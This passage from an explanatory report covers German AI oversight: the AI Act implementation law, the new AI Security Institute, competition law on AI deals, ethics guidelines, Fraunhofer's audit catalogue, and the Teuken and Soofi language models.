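That two-thirds share helps to explain the main criticism of the law. In *Deutsche Umsetzung des AI Acts kommt*, the digital industry association Bitkom calls the Bundesnetzagentur's central role pragmatic but warns of a patchwork among the 16 states. A company that sells exam-marking software to state schools could have to deal with 16 authorities, and one might accept its documentation while another demands changes. Bitkom therefore wants the Bundesnetzagentur to have binding means of coordination and uniform instructions for enforcement.

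The law does not go that far. The coordination centre can advise and persuade, but it cannot overrule a state authority or BaFin.

Officials reply that the "hybrid" structure leaves oversight with whoever knows a field best. The Bundesnetzagentur argues that this avoids duplication and lets companies keep their existing contacts. It also points out that the states may delegate their supervision of AI systems to the agency. In a Bundestag speech published by the Bundesregierung (2026), the digital ministry argued more broadly that if Germany regulated away every risk in advance, others would set the standards.

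The argument from expertise is convincing for banks, since BaFin has long experience with their risk models. It is weaker for schools and social services, where it is less clear which state office already knows how to examine an AI system. Federalism is probably the more important reason there, because a federal agency policing state authorities would raise constitutional problems. Delegation could solve much of this if enough states chose it.

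### What the authorities can enforce before December 2027

For now, the dispute is partly theoretical because most duties for high-risk systems do not yet apply. The EU postponed them through the Digital Omnibus, an amendment to the AI Act that took effect on 27 July 2026, two days before the KI-MIG. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the duties will apply from 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, credit and border control, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety rules already cover, such as toys.

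The authorities can already enforce the bans and the transparency rules. The provider of the hiring tool has until December 2027 to produce the technical documentation for a high-risk system, but the tool is already barred from inferring applicants' emotions from a video interview. The bank may not use social scoring, and the border system may not rely on a face database built by indiscriminately collecting pictures from the internet. Apps that generate fake nude images of real people have also been banned since 2 December 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026).

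The postponement also affects the review of the German law. The government must evaluate the new structure within 18 months, by the end of January 2028. By then the first high-risk duties will have applied for less than two months, so the evaluation will have little evidence of whether 16 state authorities interpret them differently. A second evaluation, due by the end of July 2029, should have more.

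### The decision to found AISI Germany

The National Security Council, which the chancellor chairs, decided on 8 June 2026 to create an institute for AI security. According to The Decoder's *Germany's National Security Council greenights an AI Safety Institute*, the institute is to analyse the capabilities and risks of modern models, cooperate with similar bodies abroad and develop common standards with them. It is modelled on Britain's AI Security Institute, known for testing new systems before their release. Die Zeit's *Bundesregierung gründet Sicherheitsinstitut für künstliche Intelligenz* (2026) adds that the institute is also supposed to review laws for emergencies.

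Germany endorsed an international statement supporting AI safety institutes in Seoul in May 2024. *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries* (Wählisch, 2026) recounts that the idea attracted wider public attention only after a debate about whether Claude Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic, could be used to attack the German financial system.

The institute started in Berlin on 31 August 2026 with little ceremony, according to dpa-AFX's *Deutsches KI-Sicherheitsinstitut geht in Berlin an den Start* (2026). In its first phase it is a "virtual" institute built around existing capacity at the BSI, which covers security, and the Bundesnetzagentur, which covers safety. A security test might measure how well a model finds exploitable flaws in hospital software, while a safety test might check whether an agent stays within its permissions when nobody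 is attacking it.

Invest in Berlin's *Berlin Gets Germany's New AI Safety Institute* (2026), a summary of the federal announcement, lists cyber risks and, increasingly, loss of control over powerful systems as the institute's main subjects. The institute is already in contact with its counterparts in France and Britain and with the EU's AI Office.

Its exact remit is less clear. In *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute* (2026), the legal researchers Pralle, Frei and colleagues note that the council's decision seems to be mainly about cybersecurity, while the government has announced a broader second phase that also covers the opportunities of AI. Others have proposed adding chemical, biological and nuclear risks. Pralle and colleagues would also include specialised models, such as genome-trained models that could help someone design a dangerous pathogen, but they warn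 that defining the remit too broadly could overstretch the institute.

### Would developers share unreleased models with it?

An institute that tests only published models learns about a danger at the same time as everyone else. To be more useful, it needs access before release. No German law forces developers to give AISI Germany that access, so the institute depends on their trust.

Pralle and colleagues see a problem with the two offices at the institute's core, because the Bundesnetzagentur enforces the AI Act and the BSI has its own enforcement powers in information security. A developer that showed the institute an unreleased model and admitted that one of its safeguards fails might worry that the Bundesnetzagentur would use this knowledge to ask the European Commission, which supervises general-purpose models, to act. A cautious legal department would advise against sharing such information.

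The government said explicitly in its announcement that AISI Germany is not a regulator, and the BSI has said that the institute will not carry out regulatory work or market surveillance. Pralle and colleagues find this promising but would go further. They suggest that the institute share only general findings with the two offices, and nothing confidential about an individual developer.

That would be hard to arrange while the offices supply the core. The KI-MIG also allows enforcement authorities to exchange information, including trade secrets, where strictly necessary for their tasks under the AI Act. The provision does not mention the institute, but because of it a developer has some reason to want a legal guarantee rather than a description of the mandate.

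A strict separation would also have a drawback. Wählisch considers one of the most important open questions to be what happens when the institute's researchers discover a serious risk. An institute without powers of its own has to tell somebody who has them, which is what a developer may fear. A rule that defines in advance which dangers the institute must report, and to whom, would probably reassure developers more than a promise of complete confidentiality that no government could keep in an emergency. Even a clear separation does not guarantee access. Pralle and colleagues point to reports that the British institute has also had difficulties getting it.

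### Budget, legal form and permanent seat

The launch announcement did not specify staff positions or a budget, and the two responsible ministries did not answer an enquiry about them, according to famesystems' *Germany Launches AI Safety Institute AISI to Assess AI Risks* (2026). The staffing estimate for the KI-MIG does not cover the institute because it dates from March, before the council's decision.

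Bitkom has asked for at least 100 million euros for the first two years and 75 million a year after that. Other proposals start at 60 million a year, and the British institute receives 66 million pounds. The people making these demands want a strong institute, but the amounts look reasonable compared with the British funding.

Pay may be as much of an obstacle as total funding. Bodies that depend on federal funding may not normally pay their employees more than comparable federal staff, while AI companies pay specialists far more. Bitkom's *AI Security Institute* (2026) calls for a statutory exception, and for the digital ministry to take the lead so that the institute can decide quickly. It also calls for the institute to avoid duplicating the work of the BSI or the Bundesnetzagentur, which is difficult to do while keeping it at a distance from them.

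Pralle and colleagues favour a limited company owned by the federal government, with SPRIND, the federal agency for disruptive innovation, as the precedent. A special law lets SPRIND approve higher salaries itself when there are compelling reasons and carry over part of its money into later years. Pralle and colleagues stress that the legal form achieves little without such a law.

On 27 October 2026, the Deutscher Bundestag's *Schrittweiser Ausbau des KI-Sicherheitsinstituts AISI* (2026) reported the government's answer to a parliamentary question. The government said it had no concrete plans yet for the institute's long-term organisation, staff or funding, and would expand the institute step by step.

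The institute's permanent seat is also undecided. Berlin is the location for the first phase because it is close to the government. Munich, Darmstadt, Dresden and Saarbrücken had supporters, and the Saarland, which offered to help with the rent, intends to try again for the second phase. In Bonn, the institute would have been next to the BSI's headquarters.

### What the Bundeskartellamt can do about AI companies

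Unlike these bodies, the Bundeskartellamt can prevent a large technology company from gaining control of a promising AI developer, provided that German merger control applies. That usually depends on turnover, and a young AI company may have almost none in Germany. Since 2017 the authority has therefore also been able to review deals worth more than 400 million euros, but only if the target company has substantial operations in the country.

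Microsoft's 2019 investment in OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, did not meet that condition because OpenAI was hardly active in Germany at the time. The Bundeskartellamt announced in November 2023 that this first investment had probably given Microsoft significant influence over OpenAI. By the time Microsoft invested billions more in 2023, ChatGPT had many German users, but the authority did not treat the later investment as a new merger because the influence already existed. It said it would look again if that influence grew.

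In March 2024 Microsoft hired nearly all the staff of Inflection, a start-up with a chatbot called Pi, and paid to license its technology without buying the company. The Bundeskartellamt concluded that November that such a deal can still count as a merger, since the people and the technology were most of what Inflection had. It again could not review the deal, because Inflection lacked substantial operations in Germany. The decision still matters for later cases, because it means a buyer cannot avoid German merger control simply by hiring a rival's employees instead of buying its shares.

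Section 19a of the competition act, in force since 2021, covers companies' conduct rather than mergers. The Bundeskartellamt must first find that a company is of "paramount significance for competition across markets", as it has for Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta and, in September 2024, Microsoft. It can then prohibit certain practices, such as favouring the company's own services, obstructing compatibility with competitors' products or combining user data from different services without giving users a real choice. The company must show that its conduct is justified. Appeals go straight to the Federal Court of Justice, which saves time.

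If Microsoft designed Office so that only its own AI assistant worked properly in it, the Bundeskartellamt could use section 19a to intervene before competitors disappeared. It could not use the provision to undo Microsoft's investment in OpenAI. Section 19a would apply to a specialised AI developer only after the Bundeskartellamt had designated that company separately.

The KI-MIG has given the Bundeskartellamt a new source of information. Market surveillance authorities must involve it when a case touches on its field, and the two sides may exchange trade secrets where strictly necessary. While examining the hiring tool, the Bundesnetzagentur might discover that the provider can get a language model only by also buying cloud services from the same company. It would then have a legal basis for telling the Bundeskartellamt, which is also in Bonn.

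## Ethical principles, a test catalogue and a European language model

Bonn-based Deutsche Telekom adopted rules for its own use of AI in 2018, three years before the European Commission proposed the AI Act. Around the same time, philosophers and computer scientists in the region began working out how to test AI systems against such principles. Fraunhofer IAIS turned their work into a test catalogue and later helped train a language model for all 24 official EU languages.

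### Deutsche Telekom's nine guidelines

Trend Hunter's *Deutsch Telekom's Nine Guidelines Ensure Safe and Fair AI Use* lists the guidelines as responsible, careful, supporting, transparent, secure, reliable, trustworthy, cooperative and illustrative. Some describe practical measures. Deutsche Telekom says it defines who is responsible for which AI system and stays ready to intervene to prevent or limit damage. It does not consider the guidelines a "silver bullet".

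Manuela Mackert, then chief compliance officer, asked all units that used or developed AI to help draft the policy, which Deutsche Telekom calls binding on everyone in the company. According to Ethisphere's *Deutsche Telekom*, she also consulted suppliers, regulators and other technology companies about their failures. Another guideline gives developers methods for applying the principles. Detecon's *Digital ethics framework for Deutsche Telekom* mentions self-assessments and ethical design as tools, though Detecon is a consultancy in the Telekom group and helped build the framework.

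Outsiders can read the guidelines and check a few things as customers, such as whether a service assistant makes clear that it is a machine. It is much harder for them to find out who is responsible for the assistant or how it did in a self-assessment. Only Telekom can disclose how often an assessment led it to change or drop a system, which outsiders would need to know to judge whether the guidelines have any effect.

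### Gabriel's argument that AI systems do not think

Deutsche Telekom's *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence* start from the idea that AI is at first just a tool and neutral in itself. Markus Gabriel, a philosopher at the University of Bonn, disagrees. He is best known for arguing that the world, in the sense of a totality containing everything, does not exist (Lüber, 2026, *Does the world even exist?*).

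Gabriel also argues that AI systems do not think. He set out the case in *The Meaning of Thought*, first published in German in 2018. In simplified form, it runs as follows:

1. Thinking is a sense. Sight puts a living being in contact with colours, and thinking puts it in contact with thoughts, which can be true or false.
2. A word such as "thinking" gets its meaning from the real thing that people use it for. "Water" meant the stuff in rivers long before anyone knew its chemical formula, and a liquid that merely looks like water is not water.
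3. In the case of thinking, the real thing is an activity of living organisms, so biology is part of what the word refers to.
4. An AI system is a model of thinking. A model can lack the essential properties of what it represents, just as nobody can live in a map of Bonn.

It follows that an AI system does not think, however good its answers are.

The third premise is the most vulnerable. Thinking could be like flying, a word people first used for birds and insects but now also use for aircraft, because feathers and muscles turned out not to be essential. The comparison with a map does not settle the question either. A simulated storm makes nobody wet, but a computer that simulates addition does produce the sum. Gabriel could reply that the result is a sum only for the people who interpret the symbols. The disagreement is then about whether thinking is more like a storm or more like addition,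 which the premises do not settle.

Much of the ethics of AI does not depend on whether AI can think, since a hiring tool that does not think can still reject someone unfairly. In a debate at the festival phil.cologne, reported by Das Goetheanum, Gabriel argued that AI is not value-neutral in the way other technologies are. Neural networks find patterns in data about human behaviour and reinforce them, so the outcome depends on the data and on who builds the system.

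Gabriel's tone has become more hopeful. In a March 2026 interview about his book *Ethische Intelligenz*, summarised in Perlentaucher's *Markus Gabriel*, he compares AI to a mirror that shows people what they are like and what they could be, though he considers the mirror "still suboptimal". Jelinek, in *Can AI Scale Ethics?*, sees a reversal in Gabriel's position on AI. But a mirror can be useful without thinking, so someone could hold the newer view without giving up the older argument.

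### Van Wynsberghe and sustainable AI

Aimee van Wynsberghe, who directs the University of Bonn's Institute for Science and Ethics (IWE), works on the environmental impact of AI, which most lists of principles from 2018 left out. In her 2021 paper *Sustainable AI*, she distinguishes AI for sustainability from the sustainability of AI. A weeding robot that lets a farmer spray less is an example of AI for sustainability. The electricity used to train its software and the raw materials for its chips concern the sustainability of AI, which she thinks receives too little attention.

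She wants people to consider the whole life of an AI product, from the first idea to its use and governance, and to ask who it harms. A company in Bonn may benefit from a model while people near a mine or data centre elsewhere suffer the damage. She therefore treats sustainability as a matter of justice as well as energy use.

Deutsche Telekom added nine principles for green AI in September 2024. The EuropaWire press release (2024) covers both sides of van Wynsberghe's distinction. The company wants to reduce the resources that AI consumes, and already uses AI to save energy in cooling systems and mobile antennas. It would have to measure both the savings and the consumption to find out which is larger.

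### From the white paper to the assessment catalogue

Fraunhofer IAIS and its partners published the white paper *Trustworthy Use of Artificial Intelligence* in 2019. Computer scientists, lawyers and philosophers, including Gabriel, wrote the paper, which proposed areas in which an auditor could examine an AI system. In July 2021 the institute published a full audit procedure, which appeared in English as *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Poretschkin, Schmitz and colleagues, 2023). It has more than 160 pages and is meant for developers as well as auditors.

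The assessment catalogue has six dimensions. For a tool that ranks job applicants, they could mean the following:

| Dimension | What an auditor would want to establish |
|---|---|
| Fairness | The tool does not put applicants at an unjustified disadvantage, for example because of age or gender |
| Autonomy and control | Recruiters can overrule the ranking, and applicants know how to complain |
| Transparency | Recruiters can understand a ranking, and experts can reproduce it |
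| Reliability | A typing error or an unusual layout does not change the result |
| Safety and security | Nobody can manipulate the data the tool relies on |
| Data protection | The tool does not reveal information about earlier applicants |

The auditor first gets an overview of the tool and then decides how much protection each dimension requires. Fairness requires a high level if the system's decisions have wide-ranging effects on personal rights. Poretschkin and colleagues name the selection of job applicants as a case where fairness is particularly relevant, so the obvious rating there would be high. The auditor can skip any dimension rated low, but reliability is always rated at least medium, because a random generator could replace a system whose errors did not matter.

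To set out the risks and objectives, the provider next identifies groups that the tool might disadvantage and explains what fairness means for this job. It must then choose a measure of fairness and a target range, which is where the procedure becomes difficult.

Suppose 200 women and 300 men apply, and 40 of the women and 90 of the men are qualified. The tool recommends half of the qualified people in each group and nobody else, which makes 20 women and 45 men. Qualified women and men have the same chance of being recommended, so the tool is fair by a measure called equal opportunity. But it recommends 10 per cent of all the women and 15 per cent of all the men, a gap of five percentage points by another measure, statistical parity.

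The catalogue allows both measures. The provider has to justify its choice and document how it deals with the conflict. It would also have to consider how it determines who is qualified. If that label comes from past hiring decisions, it may already reflect old prejudices.

The provider then documents its countermeasures at four points:

- in the data, for example by giving more weight to groups with few examples
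- in the model, by changing what the training procedure rewards
- in the surrounding software, by checking that later processing steps do not introduce a new disadvantage
- in operation, by monitoring the recommendations and any new data the tool learns from

Tests must use data that the model did not see in training. The auditor compares the results with the target range and records any gaps, but a gap does not automatically mean that the tool fails. For each dimension, the remaining risk is rated negligible, acceptable or unacceptable. The final judgement covers all six dimensions together because they can conflict. For instance, a detailed explanation of the ranking helps rejected applicants but also helps someone trying to write a CV that tricks the tool.

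### What the catalogue can and cannot settle

The catalogue sets no general pass marks, because a threshold that suits one use may be far too low for another. Poretschkin and colleagues give the example of machine translation, for which a German standardisation roadmap recommends a quality score of at least 35 out of 100 for social media posts and 45 for medical letters. This flexibility lets the procedure cover many uses, but it also means that two providers of hiring tools could choose different measures of fairness and both get a good result. The value of an assessment therefore depends heavily on whether the auditor is willing to reject weak justifications for such choices.

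The catalogue was partly a response to the BSI's AIC4 criteria for cloud services. According to Poretschkin and colleagues, AIC4 covers similar topics but gives no guidance on how to assess whether a particular system meets the requirements. The German standards institute DIN is also a partner in the two institutions' joint certification project, "Zertifizierte KI" (Certified AI), according to Fraunhofer's *Use Cases for Trustworthy AI*. North Rhine-Westphalia has supported the project. As part of the project's philosophical work, the Center for Science and Thought at the University of Bonn announced a white paper that compares the dominant, principle-based approach to AI governance with an alternative.

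In a foreword to the catalogue, Andreas Pinkwart, a former state economics minister, writes that IAIS had already used it successfully in pilot assessments with companies. He does not name the companies or describe the results, and his ministry supported the work, so this is thin evidence that the procedure finds faults. An assessment can end in a report, a seal or a certificate, according to the Lamarr Institute's *How can the trustworthiness and transparency of AI systems be guaranteed?*

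The procedure only partly suits language models. The catalogue dates from before ChatGPT and starts from a clearly defined use, which a general-purpose model does not have. An auditor could examine a hiring tool built on a language model, but not the model in all its possible uses. The catalogue's fairness measures are mainly for yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to invite someone to an interview, and help little with a written summary of a CV. Poretschkin and colleagues also assume that an application has a single AI component and do not cover how several interact. A modern assistant may combine a language model with a second model that filters its input and a third that searches documents.

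Poretschkin and colleagues state that their catalogue fully covers four points of the technical documentation required by the 2021 draft of the AI Act, and partly covers a fifth. Under the final Act, the authorities presume that a high-risk system complies if its provider follows harmonised European standards, and the catalogue is not one of these. It can still help providers organise their evidence, which could be useful for hiring tools in particular, because their providers normally carry out the required conformity assessment themselves.

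### OpenGPT-X and Teuken-7B

Fraunhofer IAIS and its sister institute IIS also led OpenGPT-X, a project to develop a European language model. The other partners included TU Dresden, the research centre in Jülich and the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI). The federal economics ministry funded the project, with further support through the Lamarr Institute and an EU programme. The consortium trained the model, Teuken-7B, on Jülich's JUWELS supercomputer and released it under an open licence on 26 November 2024. Deutsche Telekom was the first company to offer it commercially, through its subsidiary T-Systems, according to TelecomTalk's *Deutsche Telekom Launches Open-Source AI Model for European Languages*.

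The model has about seven billion parameters, or internal numbers. A later version, described in *Teuken-7B-Base & Teuken-7B-Instruct* (Ali, Fromm and colleagues, 2024), was trained on 6 trillion tokens, or units of text. The model covers all 24 languages, but very unevenly. English makes up 41.7 per cent of the tokens, and English, German, French and Spanish together make up about two thirds. Irish makes up 0.01 per cent, or roughly 600 million tokens, compared with 2.5 trillion for English.

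The tokenizer treats the languages more equally because the developers trained it on the same number of documents in each, so that it would learn common word parts in Finnish as well as in English. A tokenizer made mainly for English breaks long German or Finnish words into many small pieces, and the model has to process every piece.

Ali and colleagues measured this with "fertility", the number of tokens per word. They compared tokenizers on 2,000 sentences translated into each of the 24 languages. In 19 of them, Teuken's fertility was similar to or lower than the other tokenizers'. Its advantage was clearest in languages with long or complex words, such as Finnish, German and Hungarian.

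The number of tokens per word affects both the cost of processing a text and how much text a model can handle at once. As an illustration, if one tokenizer uses three tokens per German word and another uses two, a letter of 1,200 words has 3,600 tokens with the first and 2,400 with the second. If the provider charges by the token, processing the letter costs a third less with the second. Teuken can handle 4,096 tokens at a time, which is enough for about 1,365 words at three tokens per word and 2,048 at two.

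### How Teuken compared with its rivals

The developers tested the version trained to follow instructions against models of up to eight billion parameters. They used translated versions of four standard tests, which cover school science, common sense, resistance to popular misconceptions and broad knowledge. The average scores, in per cent of correct answers, were:

| Model | 21 languages | Six major languages | 15 other languages |
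|---|---|---|---|
| Teuken-7B | 57.0 | 59.8 | 55.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B (Meta) | 56.3 | 62.3 | 53.8 |
| Salamandra-7B (Barcelona) | 54.3 | 56.5 | 53.5 |
| Mistral-7B (France) | 52.7 | 61.3 | 49.2 |

Teuken led Llama by only 0.7 points overall, and Llama was better in the major languages. More convincingly, Teuken scored only 3.9 points lower outside those languages, compared with drops of 8.5 for Llama and 12.1 for Mistral. On broad knowledge, however, Teuken scored 45.4 per cent across the 21 languages, while Llama scored 57.6. Teuken was also weak in mathematics and programming.

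The tests did not include Croatian, Irish or Maltese, so they provide no evidence of performance in Irish, the language with the least training data. The developers also excluded small models that had learned from larger ones, though some of these small models would have been strong competitors. All of the models are now old, so the scores are mainly of historical interest.

Partway through training, the developers tried replacing part of the data with English-only educational web pages, and average performance across languages rose by 3 per cent. Good English text can therefore improve a model's answers in other European languages, such as Estonian, and a larger share of text in those languages does not automatically make a better European model.

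### From Teuken to Soofi

The next project, Soofi ("Sovereign Open Source Foundation Models"), began in 2025, and IAIS and Lamarr researchers are again among the technical leads. The economics ministry provided 20 million euros until the end of July 2026, according to KI-Bundesverband (2025), the industry association that coordinates the consortium. L3S Research Center's *SOOFI Launches* describes the goal as a model with around 100 billion parameters.

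Deutsche Telekom had a larger role this time. TelecomDrive reports that Leibniz University Hannover awarded it a contract worth tens of millions to provide the computing infrastructure. In a Deutsche Telekom statement (2025), board member Ferri Abolhassan called digital sovereignty critical to Europe as a business location. The company also has a commercial interest in sovereignty, since it rents out the computers.

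The first model, Soofi S, is smaller than originally planned and focuses on German and English. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (Droste, Fitzek and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with 31.6 billion parameters that uses only about 3.2 billion for each token, which reduces the computation needed to run it. It was trained on about 27 trillion tokens between March and May 2026 at Telekom's data centre in Munich.

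The training took about 253,000 hours of work by Nvidia chips. At roughly one kilowatt per chip, that is about 250 megawatt-hours, as much electricity as 70 or 80 German households use in a year. The data centre runs on renewable energy and takes its cooling water from a nearby canal. Under van Wynsberghe's approach, one would also count the manufacture of the chips and the electricity for every later use of the model.

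Droste and colleagues report that Soofi S has the highest overall scores in both languages among fully open models, whose developers publish data and code as well as parameters. The most informative comparison is with Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano, because it has the same architecture. The consortium's extra German data raised the score for German language proficiency by 15.1 points, according to The Decoder's *German AI consortium releases Soofi S, an open 30B model* (2026). But Soofi S does very badly at picking out frequent words in long texts, and it scored only 56 in German competition mathematics, while Alibaba's similarly sized Qwen3.5 reached 76.5.

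Critics called Soofi S "overtrained" because it had about 850 training tokens per parameter, while a well-known rule from 2022 recommends about 20. Teuken had nearly the same ratio as Soofi S. Michael Fromm, one of the technical leads, replied that the rule does not apply to this type of model. The rule is meant to get the most from a training budget, but a small model that trains for longer can cost less to run.

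After publication, outsiders who examined the training data found a more serious problem. The data contained reworded questions from GPQA, a science test that the consortium had used to evaluate the model. GPQA's questions are labelled "train" on the platform that hosts them, so the software had collected them as training material. The model's score on the test had risen gradually, and nobody on the team noticed. The consortium recalculated the results for all 16 models without GPQA, and the ranking stayed the same.

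IAIS's own catalogue has a rule to keep test data separate from training data, which should prevent this kind of error. The error also supports the case for openness, because outsiders could not have found the test questions in a secret dataset. The team now automatically compares its training data with all test questions.

Soofi S is sovereign only in a limited sense, since both its chips and its architecture come from an American company. Users do gain control over the finished model, because nobody can withdraw a model that a company already runs on its own servers. In *AI made in Germany* (Ermisch, 2026), Jörg Bienert of the coordinating association points to June 2026, when an American authority blocked foreign companies' access to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.

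The consortium was still preparing the general release in September 2026, after the original funding period had ended. Work on a larger model, Soofi L, had begun by July, but Ermisch says further development depends on whether the project continues. Other European projects, such as EuroLLM, still pursue Teuken's aim of covering many languages. In October, Aleph Alpha, a German company that contributed to Teuken, presented Kolibri, its own specialised model for public administration and industry. Pforzheimer-Zeitung's *Aleph Alpha* (2026) reports that the company has also agreed to form a transatlantic AI business with Cohere, a Canadian developer.
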